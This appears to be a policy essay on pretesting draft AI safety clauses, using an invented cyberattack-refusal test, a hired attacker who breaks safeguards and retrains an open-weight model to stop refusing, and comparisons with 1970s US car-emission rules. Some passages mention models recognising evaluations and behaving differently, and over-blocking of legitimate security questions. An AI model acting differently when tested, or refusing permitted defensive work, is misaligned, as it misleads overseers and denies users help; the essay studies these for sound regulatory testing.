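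The evidence that the law created new practice is weaker. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already published. For most of the measures, it found relevant statements from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the code was feasible, although a company's documents show what it promises and not always what it does. It also means that the drafters largely wrote down existing practice. The joint exercises, most of METR's reviews and the research on evaluation awareness came from voluntary work or from governments without an evaluation law of their own.

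A technology-forcing rule, which deliberately requires more than industry can do today, works best when everyone can tell whether industry has met it. Regulators can measure whether a car's exhaust contains less of a pollutant. With alignment tests, a company under pressure to show progress might produce models that are better at passing without being better aligned, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

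Separating the three duties narrows the dispute. Cotra's objection applies mainly to a duty to pass, since she wants more public evidence and a duty to publish would provide it. Results would be much more useful to reviewers if developers also had to report the number of runs and different scenarios, every earlier attempt, and how often the model appeared to recognise the test. Companies already have most of this information. None of it reveals how to build a better model, although some scenarios would have to stay secret to remain useful.

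A duty to test is also defensible now, provided that nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. Tests are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One dangerous action in 300 runs shows that the model is capable of it, whether or not the model recognised the test, but a model with 300 clean runs could still act dangerously. A numerical pass mark for misbehaviour, however, would require a reliable measure of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), which no developer or institute has.

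American states may not have long to develop their approach. A presidential order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have overridden much of state law, according to Mowshowitz. If Congress passes a similar bill, New York's law could lose much of its force before developers have published many reports under it.

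## How a draft AI safety rule could be tested

No government appears to have tested a draft AI safety duty on real models before enacting it. Open Loop's participants read the EU's draft and answered questions about it. Most of the evidence on watermarks and evaluations appeared after lawmakers had fixed the wording.

The closest official guide is the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries. The toolkit treats sandboxes requested by firms as the standard case, but it also describes a "regulator-driven" kind, in which officials start the trial to compare a new rule design with the current one. It recommends a testing plan with outcome metrics, an agreed exit plan and a final evaluation.

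The procedure described here keeps those elements and has seven steps:

1. Rewrite the clause as a measurable claim.
2. Choose models from several developers.
3. Fix the pass marks.
4. Have independent teams run the test while someone tries to defeat it.
5. Publish the data.
6. Change, keep or drop the clause.
7. Set a date to retest.

This sequence combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has run it as a whole. The hired attacker, the deliberately unsafe model, the agreement check between two teams and the retest date are not in the OECD's outline. They are included because of weaknesses in earlier trials.

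### Turning the clause into a claim

Suppose a draft law says that a developer "must ensure that its model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks". This clause and all the test figures below are invented. The example is about a model helping malicious users because that is easier to measure than what a model might do of its own accord, which may change when the model recognises that it is being tested.

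Officials first have to decide what "reliably" and "help" mean. Their version might be:

- Out of 600 requests for help with an attack, the model gives usable help with no more than 12 (2%).
- Out of 300 legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems, it refuses no more than 15 (5%).

Without the second limit, the easiest way to comply would be to block every question about security. A grading guide defines usable help. For example, working code that exploits a particular flaw counts, but a general explanation of how fraudulent emails work does not.

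A sample of 600 separates good models from bad ones fairly well. A model that really helps with 1% of such requests would pass about 99% of the time, and one that helps with 4% would pass less than 1% of the time. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 58% of the time, so borderline cases need a larger sample.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues for treating policies in general as hypotheses to test and revise. It recommends simulating a rule before deployment, mainly to reveal unintended consequences, and acknowledges that simulations are simplified. A simulation might have shown officials that companies would block too much, but measuring how often models refuse requires testing real models.

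### Choosing the models and the pass marks

The example test covers six models from six developers. Four are hosted on their developers' servers, and two are open-weight. Officials choose the models themselves to reduce the selection bias that comes with volunteers, and if a developer declines to take part, testers use an ordinary paid account. Six models are too few for random assignment, so the test cannot estimate how many real attacks the clause would prevent.

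Testers also include a copy of model A with its safeguards switched off. If this copy passed, the test would be useless.

Before anyone runs a model, officials publish the results that the clause itself needs.

| Question | The clause survives if |
|---|---|
| Can firms comply? | At least three of the four hosted models meet both limits |
| Can a regulator check? | Two teams agree closely when they grade the same answers, and reach the same verdict on at least six of the seven systems |
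| Does it serve its purpose? | A hired attacker with 80 hours per model gets usable help with no more than 10 of 100 new requests from any model that passed |

The OECD recommends working out a sandbox's objectives with its core stakeholders, including industry. Officials should also consult developers on the pass marks, but officials alone should set them, because developers have a stake in the result.

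### Running it twice

Two teams from different organisations each draw 600 harmful requests from a secret bank. They first rehearse by grading the same 400 answers. Team 1 marks 40 of them as usable help and Team 2 marks 44, but only 30 answers are on both lists. The teams give the same grade to 376 answers, or 94%.

That sounds better than it is. Most answers are plain refusals, so two teams grading at random at those rates would still agree on 81%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

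kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is below the 0.8 that officials had required. The teams find that they disagreed mostly about code with one step missing, so they rewrite the guide and grade 400 new answers. Kappa rises to 0.91, so the main test can begin.

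| System | Usable help, Team 1 (of 600) | Usable help, Team 2 (of 600) | Legitimate requests refused (of 300, average) | Usable help after attack (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B, hosted | 7 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| C, hosted | 9 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| D, hosted | 31 | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| E, open-weight | 8 | 6 | 9 | 94 |
| F, open-weight | 52 | 47 | 2 | 95 |
| A without safeguards | 431 | 419 | 0 | Not attacked |

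The teams disagree only about model C, in which one found 9 failures and the other 14. Chance would often produce a gap that large. Together they found 23 failures in 1,200 requests, just under the 24 that a 2% limit allows, so C passes.

The attacker occasionally gets past the safeguards of models A, B and C. Model E also passed the ordinary test, but its weights are public, so the attacker retrains it until it stops refusing.

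The work would take about 3,000 hours.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write 1,500 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, at 30 minutes each | 900 |
| Two teams grade 900 answers from each of seven systems, at 5 minutes each | 1,050 |
| Both teams grade 400 answers in each of two rehearsals | 133 |
| Attack six models for 80 hours each and grade the results | 530 |
| Organise, analyse and publish | 400 |

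At £120 an hour, the test would cost about £360,000. Officials would need about 17 weeks: three to settle the claim to be tested and the pass marks, six to write requests and rehearse, four to run the tests and attacks, and four to analyse the results and hear from developers. Australia set aside far more, A$6.5 million, for its trial of age checks.

### Publishing the results and deciding

Testers would publish the grading guide, both teams' counts, the hours spent and a sample of the requests, which is far more than the FCA published about its stablecoin trial. They would withhold any answers that would help a criminal, and they would keep the other requests private so that developers could not train models on them.

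Developers will want to keep some details of their safeguards secret. The terms of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic are a reasonable model. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

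Based on these results, firms can comply with the clause, since models A, B and C pass, and a regulator can check that they do. But the clause does not achieve its purpose, because a developer could lawfully release model E and anyone could then remove its refusals. Officials should therefore keep the clause for hosted models and drop it for open-weight ones. They should also draft a separate duty to test what an open-weight model can do once its refusals are removed, and that duty would need its own test.

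Other results would have sunk the clause completely:

- The copy without safeguards passes.
- Kappa stays below 0.8 after two rewrites of the guide, so that a model's fate depends on who grades it.
- The attacker easily breaks every hosted model that passed, so that a pass tells the public nothing.

If only one hosted model had met the limits, lawmakers would have had a harder choice between loosening the limits, postponing them, or keeping them to push the other developers to meet them.

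US agencies could fit such a test into their existing rulemaking process by publishing the results with the draft rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as substantive rules, which an agency must publish for comment before adopting. A test of a specific draft would also have a stronger legal basis than the SEC's fee pilot. However, according to the paper, some AI rules are likely to fall under exceptions for military and foreign affairs or emergencies, and an agency that used one could skip public comment.

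### Who could run it

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers are for enforcing duties already in the AI Act, so the Commission probably could not use them to compel access to models for testing a draft rule.

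Staffing would also limit testing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The hypothetical test would use about 5% of the unit's staff time for a year. The unit could test one or two clauses a year alongside its other work, but not a whole act.

Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but it cannot compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article critical of the plan. In November the House of Commons' Business,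 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models and of independent checks on safety claims among the gaps in UK regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets US developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That would just cover the four weeks of testing in the example. But the programme tests only hacking ability, and its benchmarks are classified, so officials could not publish the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials finished the framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that they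 had still not published it and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the American threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody to catch errors, and recommends federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. The same reasoning applies to testing a rule, so the ministry that drafted the clause should not judge the results.

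An AI institute could supply one team, and a university or an accredited laboratory could supply the other. A laboratory that expects to sell the test once it becomes compulsory has an interest in finding that the clause works, so it should not be the only tester. Standards bodies have no AI models of their own and usually work slowly, but they could maintain the grading guide after the trial.

### Firms that want the test to fail

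A developer that dislikes a clause can make a half-hearted attempt to comply and report that compliance is impossible. Carmakers have faced a similar suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The case ended in a court-approved settlement.

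Testing several developers is the best protection against false claims that a rule is impossible to meet, because a single success disproves them. In the example, the developer of model D would have to explain why three competitors met the limit and it did not. An outside team could also try to make D comply. It might spend 240 hours, at a cost of about £29,000, building a filter that checks the hosted model's incoming requests and outgoing answers. If the filter cut D's failures from 31 to 11, the developer could have met the limit.

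Regulators can also get evidence from suppliers. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether carmakers could meet new exhaust limits, it also demanded data from the companies that made the control devices. Those companies provided 116 of the 500 test vehicles. Companies that sell AI safety filters would have a similar reason to show that compliance is possible, and possibly to exaggerate how easy it is.

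Some large developers may want a rule to pass the test even if compliance is expensive, because they can bear the expense more easily than smaller rivals. Testers should therefore record the cost of compliance as well as the pass rate. Naming developers in the published results would discourage them from failing deliberately, but it would also discourage them from volunteering. If testers can buy access without a developer's consent, naming is the better choice.

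### Whether testing delays protection

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They support California's SB 53 as a partial solution because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the clause is unworkable, and that the test would reveal this. If the test delays the law by four months, it is worth doing when

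0.3 × cost of enacting an unworkable clause > 4 × monthly harm from having no rule

A government should skip the test when the harm the rule targets is severe and a bad rule would be easy to correct. In other cases, testing often adds almost no delay, because officials can test a draft while legislators debate it. The EU took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into law, which was long enough to run a 17-week trial many times. Legislators can also enact the disclosure duties first and set the pass mark once the test results are in.

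Opponents of a rule can delay it by repeatedly asking for more trials, so the law that authorises the test should set a date for deciding on the rule, whether or not the results are ready.

### How long a result lasts

The length of task that AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, by Kinniment and colleagues' estimate. Over *m* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

It would therefore more than double during the 17 weeks of the example test, and grow tenfold in a year. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the trend but doesn't test whether the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong.

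Models' ability to refuse harmful requests may change at a different speed from their ability to complete long tasks. But a model's refusal score is probably out of date within months, because new models replace old ones, attackers find new methods, and longer tasks give a model more chances to help with part of an attack without recognising the attack.

Other findings last longer. If two teams disagree about how to grade unfinished code, the grading guide is at fault, whichever model wrote the code. Anyone with the weights of an open model will still be able to retrain it next year, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. The statute should therefore contain the lasting parts of the rule, which are the duty to refuse and its limitation to hosted models, and the legislature should let an agency set the 2% limit and the list of attacks.

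The first retest could reasonably take place after six months, or sooner if an attacker breaks a model that had passed. Testers could reuse the guide but would need new requests. If the retest is late, the old limit should stay in force, because automatic expiry would reward whoever delayed the retest.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* argues that legal uncertainty cannot be fully removed before a rule applies, and that regulators need some of it to learn, because firms and authorities have to work out together what abstract requirements mean in practice. This is a good argument against trying to test every word. It is weaker where a quick rehearsal would expose an ambiguity, as with "usable help", because companies would otherwise each discover it separately and pay lawyers to interpret it.

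### Rules meant to run ahead of technology

A technology-forcing rule deliberately requires something that is not yet feasible, so it would fail a feasibility test. In December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a cut of at least 90% in two exhaust pollutants, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by the 1975 model year, which carmakers could not yet achieve. The law was meant to "force the state of the art", a phrase the D.C. Circuit quoted.

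Congress also let a carmaker ask the EPA for a one-year suspension if it had tried in good faith and could establish that the technology was not available. It required the National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, to study feasibility in the meantime. Unlike a company relying on the AI Act's feasibility clause, the carmaker had to apply publicly and before the deadline.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. Of about 500 test vehicles, only one met the limits, and none had run the required 50,000 miles. The EPA relied instead on a prediction:

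emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA used a factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that emissions would fall as the cars aged. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41. It would emit 0.75 grams per mile under the Academy's factor, well over the limit.

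The court divided the burden of proof. The manufacturers had to produce data because they held them, and they had done so. The EPA could respond with a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable, and the judges had serious doubts about that. The judges also compared the harm from each mistake. A needless one-year suspension of the limits would cause modest extra pollution, while wrongly refusing one could lead to job losses. If the EPA then relaxed the limits late because one company could not comply, it would also punish the company that had invested most in cleaner cars.

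The court sent the case back to the EPA, which gave the industry an extra year but set interim limits, as Time reported. Almost all carmakers still fitted catalytic converters for 1975, at significant cost, according to a report published by the California Air Resources Board. Congress reset the schedule in 1977, and new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to the EPA. The rule did force carmakers to adopt the technology, but the interim limits and later deadlines were part of how it worked. Legal Planet's *Weakening vehicle standards ignores decades of successful innovation* (2018) credits the 1970 law with the converter and says that patents surged each time regulators tightened the limits.

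The case does not show that lawmakers must prove a rule feasible before enacting it. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan for being infeasible, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976). But Congress knew how far behind the industry was, and the EPA prescribed a method for measuring emissions in 1971, four years before the deadline. An ambitious AI clause can likewise require something firms cannot do today, but a regulator must still be able to check whether they comply.

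Suppose legislators wanted hosted models to help with no more than 0.1% of attack requests by 2029. By the 3/*n* rule, checking this would take at least 3,000 requests per model, which would be expensive but possible. Model A, the best in the example, helped with 8 of 1,200 requests, or 0.7%. If developers presented figures like these and applied for a suspension, a regulator that still expected them to meet the limit would have to publish its forecast and the margin of error. With only eight failures, model A's true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.3%, so the regulator would need more data to make a forecast.
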